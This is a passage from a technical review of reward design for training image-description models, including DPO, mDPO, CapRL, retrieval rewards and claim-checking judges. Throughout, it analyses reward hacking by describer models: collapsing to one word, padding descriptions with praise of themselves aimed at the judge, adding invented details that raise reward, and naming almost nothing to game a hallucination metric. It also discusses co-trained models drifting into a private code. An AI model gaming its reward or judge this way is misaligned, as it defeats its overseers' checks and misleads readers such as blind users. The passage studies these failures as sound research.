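The larger reward model raised the general rating by 5.6 points but left the hallucination score unchanged. The extra facts and penalties together raised the hallucination score by 0.3. This gain could be due to chance, because the margin of error with 96 questions is 0.4 if the score differences between two versions have a standard deviation of 2 per question.

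It is also unclear how well GPT-4 graded the answers, because it was given object labels and a human answer but not the images. Sun and colleagues report that its judgments about hallucinations matched people's in 94% of cases for two models. But Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *RLHF-V* that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on the same benchmark because the labels and human answers were too incomplete, so they used human graders instead.

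### Training on pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a describer on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty, π* = π₀ · exp(r/β) / Z. Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is the same for two descriptions of one image, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting this difference into the earlier loss, with the model in training π_θ in place of π*, gives

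L = −log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x))).

The reward for a description now depends on how much more likely the describing model has become to write it. Before training, neither description's probability has changed, and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred description and halving that of the other lowers the loss to 0.63. However, the loss would also be 0.63 if the preferred description became half as likely and the other became an eighth as likely, because the loss depends only on how much one probability changes relative to the other.

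RLHF-V applies DPO to pairs of responses, each made up of an original and a version that changes only the errors. Yu and colleagues used corrections rather than rankings because, they argue, people often can't agree on how to rank two long descriptions with different faults. Their annotators corrected about 1,400 responses, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments each. Objects made up 41% of the corrections, positions 20% and numbers 17%.

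If an annotator changes "two blue cups" to "two red cups", everything before the color is the same in both texts and cancels in the loss. The model therefore learns mostly from the color and little from length or style. Yu and colleagues also gave corrected words five times the weight of unchanged ones.

They then had people check 146 responses, including both image descriptions and short answers. The original model hallucinated in 109 responses, compared with 81 after the full training. Half of this improvement came from fine-tuning on an existing set of human-labeled questions, which reduced the number to 95. But that fine-tuning did not reduce false objects, which appeared in about 34% of responses until training on the corrections lowered the share to 22%. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs left 84 responses with a hallucination, only three more than the method that gave extra weight to corrected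 words.

The effect on completeness is less clear. GPT-4's score for detailed descriptions fell from 79.7 to 75.3, while its score for informativeness on MMHal-Bench rose from 33.4 to 40.0. Annotators correct errors, such as the color of the cups, but don't add missing objects, such as the cat, so these pairs offer little direct training against omissions.

Yu and colleagues planned to collect preferences from models instead of people, and the follow-up project RLAIF-V did so. This makes much larger datasets affordable. But according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the reward then misses whatever the feedback model misses.

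### How DPO can ignore the image

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, trained a small model called Bunny with DPO on 10,000 pairs, once with the images and once without them. The version trained without images did about as well on MMHal-Bench, or slightly better.

This is possible because the DPO loss doesn't require the describer to use the image. Suppose that most rejected descriptions mention a kettle and most preferred ones don't. The describer can lower its loss by making "kettle" less likely for every image, including kitchens that have one. If a(y) is a change in log-probability that depends only on the text, the loss depends on

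a(y_w) − a(y_l),

and training can make this difference as large as it likes whenever the wording alone reveals which description people rejected. Length or tone could reveal it as easily as kettles.

Wang and colleagues added a second kind of pair, with one description and two images. One is the original image m_w, and the other, m_l, is a random crop of less than 20% of it. The describer has to make the description more likely for the original:

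L = −log σ(r(m_w, y_w) − r(m_l, y_w)).

A change that depends only on the text now contributes a(y_w) − a(y_w) = 0, so this loss stays at 0.69 until the describer's probabilities depend on the image. Their method, mDPO, also includes a term that discourages the preferred description from becoming less likely than it was at the start, which they had often seen happen with ordinary DPO.

They tested the method on two models with AMBER, a benchmark that checks the objects in descriptions of about 1,000 images.

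| Describer | Training | Descriptions with a hallucination | Objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, 3 billion parameters | None | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| | DPO | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| | mDPO | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | None | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| | DPO | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| | mDPO | 24.5% | 52.4% |

After training, Bunny's descriptions were more accurate but less complete, with coverage 8.2 points lower. Wang and colleagues call this loss minor, but it might matter to readers who depend on the descriptions. LLaVA-1.5 had fewer hallucinations after mDPO with no loss of coverage, so describing less can't fully explain its improvement.

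The experiment without images is limited evidence that ordinary DPO neglects images. Ordinary DPO raised Bunny's MMHal-Bench score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so the versions trained with and without images may have done equally well because neither learned much. The rise to 2.96 with mDPO is better evidence, although mDPO also changes how the loss treats preferred descriptions. A model could also partly satisfy mDPO's image pairs by recognizing heavily cropped pictures, without checking individual claims.

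Other researchers have tried to choose rejected descriptions that expose the habits of the model being trained. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes POVID, which has GPT-4V insert false details into correct answers. POVID also adds noise to images and uses the trained model's own guesses as rejected answers. In *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024), the rejected descriptions begin with an accurate sentence and continue with what the model would write from language habits alone.

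Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *P²-DPO* (2026) criticizes existing pairs for focusing too little on vision and for coming from sources other than the describer being trained. If a describer never confuses red cups with blue ones, a pair about that mistake teaches it little, so P²-DPO has the describer generate its own pairs. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty to decide where training should have the most effect. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) extends the criticism to text supplied with the image. Some methods give the describer an auxiliary description as a hint, but the loss doesn't require the hint to affect which answer the describer prefers.

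### One judge that favors short texts and one that favors long ones

Asking an existing model to score descriptions requires no human comparisons. In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested two such judges as baselines for their own reward, which measures how well another model can answer questions from the description. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO, using each judge's scores as the reward in turn. One judge was UnifiedReward-2.0, a reward model with 3 billion parameters, and the other was Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself. Both were given almost identical instructions to rate how comprehensive, detailed and accurate the description was on a scale from 1 to 5.

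With UnifiedReward as the judge, the descriptions became shorter until the describer wrote only ":description". Xing and colleagues attribute this to the judge's training, which included many captions from image-generation datasets. These captions are usually short and mention only the main objects. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge, the descriptions grew longer and became filled with passages unrelated to the image. Since the instructions were nearly the same, the opposite results must come mainly from the judges' biases.

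In one example, the describer trained with the Qwen judge described a bar chart of survey results. After listing many figures and speculating about their meaning, it added paragraphs praising its own text as "an excellent example of how to approach and describe an image". It praised the same qualities that the judge had to rate, such as detail and completeness. The figures were also unreliable. The description gave 51% for people aged 50 to 64, but the chart shows a total of 92% for that group.

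Xing and colleagues measured how much information the descriptions carried by having a text-only model use them to answer questions. The averages cover eleven benchmarks, four of which are shown separately.

| Reward | Charts (ChartQA) | Infographics (InfoVQA) | General images (MMStar) | General images (SEED) | Average of all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.6 | 40.2 | 46.4 | 64.1 | 39.9 |
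| UnifiedReward judge | 54.9 | 33.6 | 45.4 | 61.2 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B judge | 71.4 | 49.3 | 47.7 | 64.5 | 42.5 |

The average of 38.4 probably understates the damage from the first judge. Xing and colleagues may have tested a version from before the describer collapsed into writing only ":description", since they also print a full paragraph by the describer trained with this judge. The text-only model can also guess some answers without any information from the description, which keeps the average well above zero.

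The second judge's average of 42.5 is higher than before training, despite the padding. Most of the gain is on charts and infographics, where a longer description can list more figures. The answering model can skip irrelevant passages that a blind person with a screen reader would have to listen to. The test also counts false claims only when they lead to a wrong answer.

### A strong judge with strict instructions

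Xing and colleagues conclude that using a vision-language model as the judge is fundamentally unreliable, but both of their judges were small. *ClaimDiff-RL* used a much stronger judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, as a baseline to compare with its own rewards. The judge gave each description a whole-number score from 0 to 10, which was divided by 10 to give the reward. Its instructions were to consider both correctness and coverage of the important content, to penalize hallucination more than omission, and not to reward length for its own sake. In one run the judge received a reference caption along with the image, and in another it received only the image.

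In both runs the reward rose quickly while the descriptions became much shorter. They contained fewer false claims but left out more facts. These effects were stronger without the reference caption.

On CAPability, the benchmark with separate scores for nine attributes, the average F1 was 69.5 before reward training. It fell to 67.9 after training with the reference caption and 65.8 after training without it. The score for object counts fell most, from 44.1 to 37.0 with the caption and 31.1 without it. Counts are among the details that describers most often get wrong, so a describer that avoids risk would probably leave them out early. F1 alone can't show whether the describer omitted counts or got more of them wrong, but the rise in missing facts makes omission more likely.

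After reward training, the describers left more out of their descriptions, even though they had become better at answering questions about images. Their average score on five tests of such questions rose from 58.2 before training to 61.3 with the reference caption and 60.1 without it.

The instruction to penalize hallucination more than omission doesn't specify how much more, and the judge's actual point values are unknown, but invented values can illustrate the effect. If the judge takes off one point for a false claim and adds an average of 0.2 points for a true detail, mentioning a detail raises the expected score only if it is more than 83% likely to be true. If the judge also takes off 0.3 points for leaving out a real detail, the threshold falls to 67%. A reference caption makes omissions easier to notice, which would explain why the describer trained with one left out less.

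Whole-number marks cause another problem when training uses the standard GRPO formula, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. If seven descriptions in a group of eight get an 8 and one gets a 9, the one with the 9 has an advantage of 2.65, even if only a trivial difference led the judge to give it the higher mark.

### Whether a better judge or rubric would help

A better judge seems to prevent the crudest failures. Training on Gemini's ratings did not reduce descriptions to a single word, and Gemini was instructed not to give credit for length alone. But the model writing the descriptions still learned to leave things out, even though Gemini was one of the strongest models available at the time. In the LLaVA-RLHF experiments, a larger reward model improved only the general rating. The evidence is somewhat better for giving the judge more information, since the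 reference caption reduced the loss in F1 from 3.7 points to 1.6.

A more detailed rubric in the prompt would have the same weakness if the judge still returned only one score. The Gemini judge already had five criteria to consider. A description with one invented object and a description with three missing facts could both get a 7, and training would treat them as equally good. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes this as a loss of information and recommends scoring criteria separately, for example with checklists.

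*ClaimDiff-RL* offers a fairly direct test of this idea, because its own rewards used the same judge, starting model and training images. The judge listed individual errors, and a formula turned them into a reward. One formula raised the average F1 to 71.5, while another left it almost unchanged at 69.3. How developers combine the judge's findings can therefore matter even when the judge stays the same. Separate findings also let developers choose how heavily to penalize omissions.

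Developers can also watch the length of descriptions during training, since it changed markedly with all of these judges. A fixed target length would prevent both collapse and endless padding, but the describer could still replace risky details with safe ones. Some of this may have happened in the runs with Gemini's overall marks. In the run without a reference caption, the F1 for the number of objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1, while the F1 for camera angle rose from 63.8 to 67.3.

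## Rewards for how useful the description is to another model

An overall score from a judge reflects the judge's preferences, which the model writing the descriptions can learn to exploit. Another option is to reward that model for how well its description helps a second model, which can't see the image, to answer questions about the image, find it in a collection or redraw it. A description can help with any of these tasks and still contain false claims, so the effect on accuracy depends on which errors interfere with the task.

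### Answering questions from the text

The main example is CapRL, which Xing and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. During training, the describer writes a group of descriptions of one image. A small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, uses each description to answer multiple-choice questions, and the reward is the share it gets right:

R(c) = (1/N) Σ 1[M(c, shuffle(qₖ)) = aₖ], summed over k from 1 to N.

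Here c is the description, M is the answering model, qₖ is a question drawn at random from those about the image, and aₖ is its correct answer. The bracket counts as 1 if M's answer matches aₖ and 0 if it doesn't. If a description of the kitchen leads to six right answers in eight attempts, its reward is 0.75. The options are shuffled for each attempt because the answering model tends to choose certain positions. The trained describer averaged 47.3 on five tests with one attempt per description and 48.4 with four.

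A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote the questions and answers. Qwen2.5-VL-3B then answered each question with and without the image, and Xing and colleagues kept only the questions it got right with the image and wrong without it. This filter would usually remove "What color is the banana?" because a model can guess yellow without the image. About 75,000 images with questions remained.

The filter uses Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same model that became the describer, so the remaining questions concern things the describer could already recognize when asked directly. The reward therefore mostly trains it to include those details in its descriptions. It does little for details that the describer consistently misreads, because the filter removes questions about them. If the larger model made the same mistake when it wrote the answer, however, the question stays and the reward reinforces the error.

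CapRL raised the average score on eleven question-answering benchmarks from 39.9 to 48.3, matching Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The largest gains were on infographics (40.2 to 64.8) and charts (65.6 to 80.5), while the score on one test of general images rose from 64.1 to 70.6. This evaluation closely resembles the reward, and the model that answers the questions is a fine-tuned version of the one used in training, so part of the gain could be specific to that model. But other researchers also found large gains with their own sets of questions.

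The method needs few questions per image. Training on 20,000 images with one question each raised the average score on five tests from 40.6 to 48.0, and using three questions per image raised it to 48.5. The describer isn't told which detail the question will concern, so its best strategy is to mention as many as possible.

### False details that no question touches

Suppose the questions about the kitchen concern the number of cups, their color and the cat's position. The description "Two red cups, and a cat on the counter" leads to three right answers. If the describer adds a kettle that isn't in the picture, the answers and the reward stay the same. The kettle lowers the reward only if it misleads the answering model, for example on a question about what is on the stove. Questions usually concern things that are in the picture, so they don't test most invented objects.

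When a question does concern a detail, the reward still favors guessing. Let u be the chance that a question asks about the detail, p the chance that the describer gets it right, and g the chance that the answering model guesses correctly without any help. Stating the detail changes the expected score by

u · (p − g).

With four options and random guessing, g is 0.25, so stating a detail that is only 30% likely to be true raises the expected reward. The true g may be lower, since the filter discards questions that a similar model guessed correctly. In that case, stating details that are even less likely to be true would also raise the expected reward.

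An invented detail, such as a kettle that isn't in the image, doesn't affect the reward if no question asks about it, so the reward alone gives the model no reason to add it. But GRPO reinforces every word of a high-scoring description, and long descriptions tend to score well because they cover more questions. Any invented details in them therefore become more likely along with the true ones. This could explain why Tang and colleagues saw correctness drop late in training while the reward kept rising.

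Their other experiments suggest that the drop isn't inevitable. They trained Qwen3-VL-2B on a question-answering reward alone, with questions written by four different models. Its correctness rose from 64.5 to 65.8 on charts and fell from 82.3 to 81.9 on images that contain text. (Their full method, CCCaption, adds a reward for correctness.)

Sample descriptions in *BalCapRL* show that a description can become more complete while also gaining false details. One photograph shows a pigeon on a statue's head, with a stone hand reaching toward it. The base model didn't mention the hand. After CapRL training, the describer mentioned it but wrongly said that it wore gloves and probably belonged to a gardener. For a carved pumpkin, the base model wrote that the mouth was not visible. The trained describer correctly mentioned an open mouth with leaves inside, but falsely added that the pumpkin had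 red hair made of paper or cardboard.

### Conflicting results for one describer

Three groups have compared the trained describer, CapRL-3B, with its base model. The factuality and coverage scores below come from the paper on CapRL's successor. The image describer in that paper is probably CapRL-3B, since its question-answering scores are the same.

| Measure | Study | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
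| Question answering, eleven benchmarks | Xing and colleagues | 39.9 | 48.3 |
| Question answering, nine benchmarks | Tang and colleagues | 45.8 | 51.1 |
| CaptionQA | Ye and colleagues | 70.0 | 82.6 |
| CapMAS coverage | Xing and colleagues | 59.3 | 73.7 |
| CapMAS factuality | Xing and colleagues | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| Correctness, nine datasets | Tang and colleagues | 67.77 | 66.91 |
| DCScore | Ye and colleagues | 43.3 | 48.6 |
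| CapArena | Tang and colleagues | −6.9 | 17.6 |
| CapArena | Ye and colleagues | −34.0 | −50.6 |
| Average length | Ye and colleagues | 131 | 403 |

All three groups found that the descriptions became more useful for answering questions. Their results for correctness differed, with a fall of 0.9 points in one study and a rise of 1.2 in another, although both used the approach behind CapMAS factuality. The choice of images probably matters. In the study by Tang and colleagues, correctness fell on seven of nine datasets, by as much as 3.2 points, but rose by 2.1 points on charts. In CapRL's own evaluation, charts also had one of the largest gains in question answering.

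The disagreement matters less if we count false claims instead of measuring their share. When correctness barely changes, a description three times as long makes about three times as many false claims, assuming the number of claims grows in proportion to length. With the lengths in the table, the number of false claims per description grows by a factor of 3.2 using the lower correctness scores and 2.9 using the higher ones. This estimate is rough because the lengths come from a different set of images and the extra text may contain fewer claims per sentence. Still, a blind person who listens to the whole description would probably hear many more false claims than before, even if each sentence is as reliable as it was.

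Greater length also helps explain the gain in DCScore, which gives credit for true details missing from the reference caption. Any test of coverage favors models that write more. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) rejects one such test as a measure of hallucination because wordy models would appear to hallucinate less simply by mentioning more of the listed items.

Both groups tested the same describer on CapArena, but one found a drop of 16.6 points and the other a rise of 24.5, so length can't explain the results. The judge is a likely cause. Tang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-32B, and even their score for the base model is 27 points higher than the other group's. A small Qwen judge favored long descriptions in the training experiments with overall ratings, and the larger one may do the same. Both changes are therefore weak evidence of whether people would like the descriptions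 more or less, and a vote by human readers would be more informative than a third judge.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires reward training. *ReflectCAP* (2026) instead gives the describing model notes about common hallucinations and about details to look for. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the same number of images, this method reached 69.6% precision and 63.7% recall, compared with 68.4% and 61.0% for CapRL training.

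Additional false claims may be acceptable if the descriptions are for training other models. Xing and colleagues used CapRL-3B to rewrite the descriptions in two existing datasets without changing the images. Models pretrained on the new descriptions averaged 58.7 and 59.9 on twelve benchmarks, compared with 56.7 and 57.1 for the original descriptions. Most of these benchmarks test question answering, and *CAPEval* also found that coverage predicts performance on that task better than precision does. These gains don't show that the descriptions would be equally good for training image generators, which depend more on precision.

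### CapRL++ and a limit on length

The successor, CapRL++ (June 2026), extends the method to video. Its reward adds two terms to the share of correct answers:

R = R_accuracy + α · R_format + β · R_length.

The format term, used only for video, checks that timestamps are valid and in order. The length term is 1 for descriptions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls linearly to 0 at 3,072. Xing and colleagues found that without the length term, descriptions kept growing during training and more than 30% were cut off at the maximum length.

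This keeps descriptions from growing without limit but does little to reduce false details in ordinary ones. CapRL-3B's average length of 403, even if counted in words, is only about 500 to 600 tokens, so its descriptions could become three times as long without losing any reward.

The trade-off between completeness and correctness is clearer in the results for video than in those for images. Xing and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B and compared its descriptions with reference captions before and after.

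| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 89.4 → 82.3 | 33.4 → 45.4 | 48.6 → 58.5 |
| CaReBench, actions | 81.5 → 70.5 | 23.9 → 40.6 | 36.9 → 51.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 80.3 → 70.6 | 29.9 → 54.8 | 43.6 → 61.7 |

F1 rose on every test because recall had been so low, but the share of unsupported claims also rose, from 19.7% to 29.4% for objects. Xing and colleagues attribute this partly to occasional hallucinations and partly to true details missing from the references. They had tried to reduce the effect of missing details by using denser references and matching plausible extra details more leniently. Lenient matching can also hide errors, because a description of a kitchen can plausibly mention a kettle that isn't there.

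### Picking out or redrawing the image

Questions test only the details that someone thought to ask about. A reward can avoid this limit by comparing the description with the whole image, for instance using CLIP. CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained to produce similar vectors for an image and its caption. The reward is the cosine similarity s(x, y) between the vectors of image x and description y. It takes little compute and requires no human captions for the training images.

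A single similarity score captures little of how the parts of a description fit together. "Red cups beside a gray cat" and "gray cups beside a red cat" contain the same words and may get nearly the same score. In *Cross-modal Identity Mapping*, Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026) warn that the models that produce these scores are weak at judging such combinations, so using the scores as rewards invites reward hacking.

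In a retrieval reward, the description has to identify its image among others. The probability of choosing the right image x from a collection can be written as

P(x | y) = exp(s(x, y)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(xⱼ, y)/τ),

where the sum covers every image in the collection and the temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. The collection determines which facts are useful. Among beaches and forests, the word "kitchen" is enough to find the kitchen. Among fifty kitchens, the description may need the cat and the red cups.

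A false detail can also help. Suppose a description fits two kitchens equally well, so the probability of choosing the right one is 0.5. Neither contains a kettle, but the retrieval model associates kettles with the type of stove in the first. Adding "a kettle" raises the similarity by 0.020 for the right image and by 0.005 for the other. At τ = 0.01, the probability of choosing correctly rises to

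1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) = 0.82.

The describer has learned to use a word that helps this retrieval model identify the image, even though the word describes the image incorrectly in ordinary English.

A regeneration reward uses an image generator to draw a picture from the description, then compares the picture with the original image. This directly penalizes an invented kettle if the generator draws it and the comparison detects the difference. Omissions are harder to detect when the missing object is typical of the scene, since a generator may draw a stove in a kitchen even if the description doesn't mention one. The generator also has to invent whatever the description leaves open, so a completely accurate description can produce a quite different picture.

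Reconstruction-based scores may also differ little between models that describe images well. In *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (2026), which presents an evaluation rather than a training method, Qwen3-VL-2B scored 63.6 and the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B scored 64.3, while Show and Tell, an early captioning model, scored 50.5. If the differences within a group of descriptions are similarly small, GRPO will magnify them along with any noise in the comparison.

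### Information loss measured by search results

Jia and colleagues combine retrieval with a comparison of images. They first measured how much descriptions leave out, using photographs of cats and dogs from 37 breeds. A language model working from Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions could always tell cats from dogs, but it identified the breed only 40.5% of the time.

Their reward uses the description as a search query in a large collection of captioned images. The search compares texts and returns the five images whose captions are most similar to the description. The reward then has two parts:

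consistency = ‖(1/5) Σ v(xᵣ)‖

relevance = Σ (1/2)^(r−1) · cos(v(x), v(xᵣ)).

Here v gives an image's vector, scaled to length 1, x is the original image, and xᵣ is the result at rank r. Consistency is meant to measure how detailed the description is, and is high when the five results resemble each other. Relevance is meant to measure how accurate it is, and is high when the results resemble the original. Jia and colleagues add the two with equal weight and train with GRPO.

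Consistency doesn't depend on the original image, so a specific false claim can raise it. Suppose "a dog" returns images of five varied dogs, whose vectors have a pairwise similarity of 0.5, while the name of a wrong breed returns five images with a pairwise similarity of 0.9. Consistency is 0.77 for "a dog" and 0.96 for the wrong breed. If naming the wrong breed also lowers each result's similarity to the original by 0.05, relevance falls by 0.10, but the total reward is still about 0.09 higher than when the description names no breed.

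The measured results are better than this example might suggest. For Qwen2-VL-7B on 500 images with human captions, training changed the scores as follows.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 81.1 → 80.9 | 61.8 → 72.2 |
| Attributes | 66.5 → 72.5 | 42.9 → 54.1 |

The describer named more of the objects in the human captions with almost no loss of precision, and the attributes it gave became more accurate and more complete. Precision means agreement with a human caption, so the score may also penalize true details that the person left out. Unlike CapRL's question-based reward, this one can be affected by a false detail anywhere in the description, if the detail changes the search results. That may be why precision barely fell, but the studies used different describers and measures, so they don't directly compare the rewards.

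### Language drift between cooperating models

In all these methods, the second model stays fixed while the describer learns. If both learned together, they could come to use words in ways people don't. The describer might write "kettle" whenever an image shows a cat, and the other model might learn to pick pictures of cats when it reads "kettle". They would find the right image, but the descriptions would mislead human readers.

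Researchers call such changes language drift. The term covers changes in what words mean and in how natural the text sounds, so it is broader than drift in factual content. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two models negotiated in English over how to divide a set of objects. Updating both models made their language diverge from human English, so the researchers kept one fixed.

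Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) studied language drift in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. One model translated French into English, a second translated that English into German, and the reward depended on the German. The intermediate English drifted away from ordinary usage, even though both models had started with ordinary language. The best remedy combined a constraint that kept the English fluent with another that tied it to images. The second constraint matters because a model could use "a kettle on the counter" to refer to a cat and still be writing fluent English.

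Keeping the second model fixed prevents the two models from learning a shared code, but the describer can still learn to write descriptions that help that model but may be tiresome for people to read. Ye and colleagues measured a related effect by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on correctness and coverage, with and without a reward for clear and fluent language. Without the language reward, the CaptionQA score was slightly higher (76.3 compared with 75.0), but the CapArena score fell from −12.0 to −51.0 and the average length rose from 203 to 375. The language reward also enforced length limits, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of clumsy prose on the CapArena score from that of the extra text.

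## Rewards that check individual claims against the image

A reward based on usefulness misses any false detail that doesn't affect the second model's task. To penalize such details directly, several research groups have built rewards that check a description's claims against the image or a list of what it contains. The simplest of these rewards check only objects.

### Lists of objects

CHAIR, the count of false objects, can serve as a reward almost unchanged. One minus CHAIRᵢ is the share of mentioned objects that are in the image. Nguyen and colleagues trained InstructBLIP, a vision-language model from 2023, on this share alone and then on object F1, which also measures how many of the image's objects the description mentions.

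| Reward | Mentioned objects that are real | Real objects mentioned | Descriptions with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.9% | 71.3% | 60.9% |
| CHAIR only | 93.7% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| Object F1 | 93.2% | 70.2% | 17.8% |

(The main comparison in the same paper, apparently with a slightly different prompt, starts from 59.1% instead of 60.9%.)

These shares imply that, for every 100 objects present, the untrained model named roughly 71, plus 27 that weren't there. After training on CHAIR alone, it named 21 real objects and one false one, gaming the reward by naming very little. After training on F1, it named 70 real objects and five false ones, and its descriptions shortened from an average of 110 tokens to 81. The object mentions that disappeared were mostly false, but the counts don't show whether the descriptions also lost correct details about color or position.

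Training adjusted only 20 learned vectors that come before the instruction and left the image encoder and the language model frozen, so the improvement can't have come from better vision. Hand-written instructions to avoid hallucination had a weaker effect, lowering the share of descriptions with a false object from 59.1% to 45.1%, and they also lowered coverage to 63.1%.

The object lists came from human annotations, which most image collections lack. With lists from two automatic object detectors, the share of descriptions with a false object fell to 22.3% and 25.5%, still far below the starting point. The same training reduced LLaVA's share from 62.7% to 22.2%. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

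For MSCOCO images, the reward and the test use the same 80 kinds of objects, so neither would detect an invented object outside that list, such as a kettle. Neither checks what the objects are doing. One description by the trained model has zebras "standing on top of each other", but the reward checks only whether there are zebras. F1 also still rewards some guesses that are more likely to be false than true. An earlier method, MOCHa, from *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka et al., 2024), was designed to avoid a fixed list of objects by using a reward for both fidelity and adequacy.

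### Splitting the description into claims

To cover colors, counts and positions as well, Tang and colleagues split each description into smaller statements. A judge model compares each statement with the image and scores it. A second reward, for completeness, works like CapRL's, but with questions from four models instead of one. The total reward is

R = 0.05 · R_completeness + 0.95 · R_correctness.

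The judge checks at most five statements per description, and each training step uses five questions. If the judge's scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, making one statement completely wrong instead of completely right lowers the reward by 0.95/5, or 0.19, while answering one more question raises it by 0.05/5, or 0.01. Completeness can therefore hardly ever outweigh an error, but it can determine which of several equally correct descriptions gets the highest reward. When all the correctness scores in a group are equal, GRPO magnifies the small differences that remain because it divides by the spread of the group's rewards. This may be how completeness improved despite its small weight.

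Across nine datasets, training raised the average question-answering score of Qwen3-VL-2B from 50.1 to 52.8, but its average correctness only from 70.2 to 70.6. Correctness rose on six datasets, fell on two and stayed the same on one.

One likely reason is that the judge is also Qwen3-VL-2B, so it probably makes many of the same visual mistakes as the model it is training. Its instructions may also contribute. Tang, Wang and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials for “CCCaption”* contain the full prompt, which gives example scores for a picture of a brown dog running on grass. The statement "a black dog running on grass" gets a 2, while "A small brown dog ran freely across the grass" gets a 1, the lowest possible score, although it describes the picture better. A small model that follows these examples closely would penalize some true statements more than false ones.

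Five statements may also be too few to check. If a description makes 40 claims, three of them false, and the judge checks a random five, it misses all three 66% of the time. The describer still gets some signal, because false claims lower the average reward over many images.

Tang and colleagues tested each part of the reward by retraining the model without that part and measuring the results on charts and on images that contain text.

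| Training | Charts: answers | Charts: correctness | Text: answers | Text: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both, with random questions | 73.9 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 83.9 |
| Both, with selected questions | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

(The selected questions are those on which the sampled descriptions disagree most.)

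The paper concludes that a describer trained on one reward gets worse on the other measure. The clearest support is the correctness-only run, whose answers about images with text fell by almost ten points. Other results don't fit this conclusion. Training on completeness alone raised correctness on charts, and it lowered the number of answered questions on images with text, which it was supposed to raise. The full reward also didn't produce the best correctness on either kind of image.

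Chance could explain some of this. All the answer scores for images with text are multiples of 1/309, so the test apparently has 309 questions. The drop from 50.2 to 47.9 is then seven answers. The drop to 40.5 is 30 answers, which is harder to explain by chance.

### Using a reference caption to find what to check

A judge that sees only the image and the description has to identify every detail worth checking. *ClaimDiff-RL* also gives the judge a reference caption. The judge lists the points on which the two texts differ and checks the image to decide which is right on each point, so it can rule against the reference. It then labels each error with a type, such as "color_hallucination" or "detail_omission", and a severity.

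Let D be the number of differences, E_A the errors in the description weighted by severity, E_B the weighted errors in the reference, and W the largest weight. The paper tries two rewards:

R_relative = ½ − ½ · (E_A − E_B) / (W·D)

R_actor-only = 1 − E_A / (W·D)

("Actor" is the paper's word for the model in training, and the fraction in the relative reward can't go outside −1 to 1.) The formulas look quite different, but with equal weights each one is simply an average of credits over the D differences:

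| Who is wrong on this point | Relative credit | Actor-only credit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the description | 0 | 0 |
| Only the reference | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 |

The two rewards are identical when, on each point, exactly one text is wrong. They can differ when both texts are wrong on a point or neither is. Suppose the reference for the kitchen says "A stove, a sink, a window, two green cups and a cat on the counter". The description with blue cups and a kettle differs from it on five points. Both texts are wrong about the color of the cups, and only the description is wrong about the kettle, the window, the cat and the cat's location. The relative reward is 0.5/5, or 0.1, and the actor-only reward is 0.

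A description can earn full actor-only credit on a point without being better than the reference, as long as it makes no mistake. It can earn full relative credit only if the reference is wrong or omits something, so the relative reward more strongly encourages specific details.

The training results fit this. Descriptions stayed longest under the relative reward and omitted few facts. The actor-only reward steadily reduced hallucinations without a large rise in omissions. Both kept more facts than training on the same judge's overall scores, which made descriptions much shorter.

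On CAPability, the relative reward raised F1 for object number from 44.1 to 49.8 and for spatial relations from 57.9 to 64.2. Both scores are higher than Gemini 3 Pro Preview's (48.5 and 62.8), although Gemini was the judge and wrote the references. Checking a stated count may be easier than producing the right count unprompted. The describer could also have gained by mentioning counts and positions more often, since F1 penalizes omissions. Gemini was still ahead on average, at 75.7 compared with 71.5. The actor-only reward barely changed the average. Scores rose for number and color but fell for visible text (95.4 to 93.0) and style.

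When the judge finds no differences, the description gets a neutral reward instead of a perfect one. Otherwise the describer could get a perfect reward with a description too short or vague to dispute.

VCap, the method by Lu and colleagues, uses a reference in a similar way. They call the reference a witness, which brings up facts to check, and the image an adjudicator, which settles any conflict. The judge lists the problems it has confirmed and then gives three whole-number marks from 0 to 10, for correctness, completeness and text quality:

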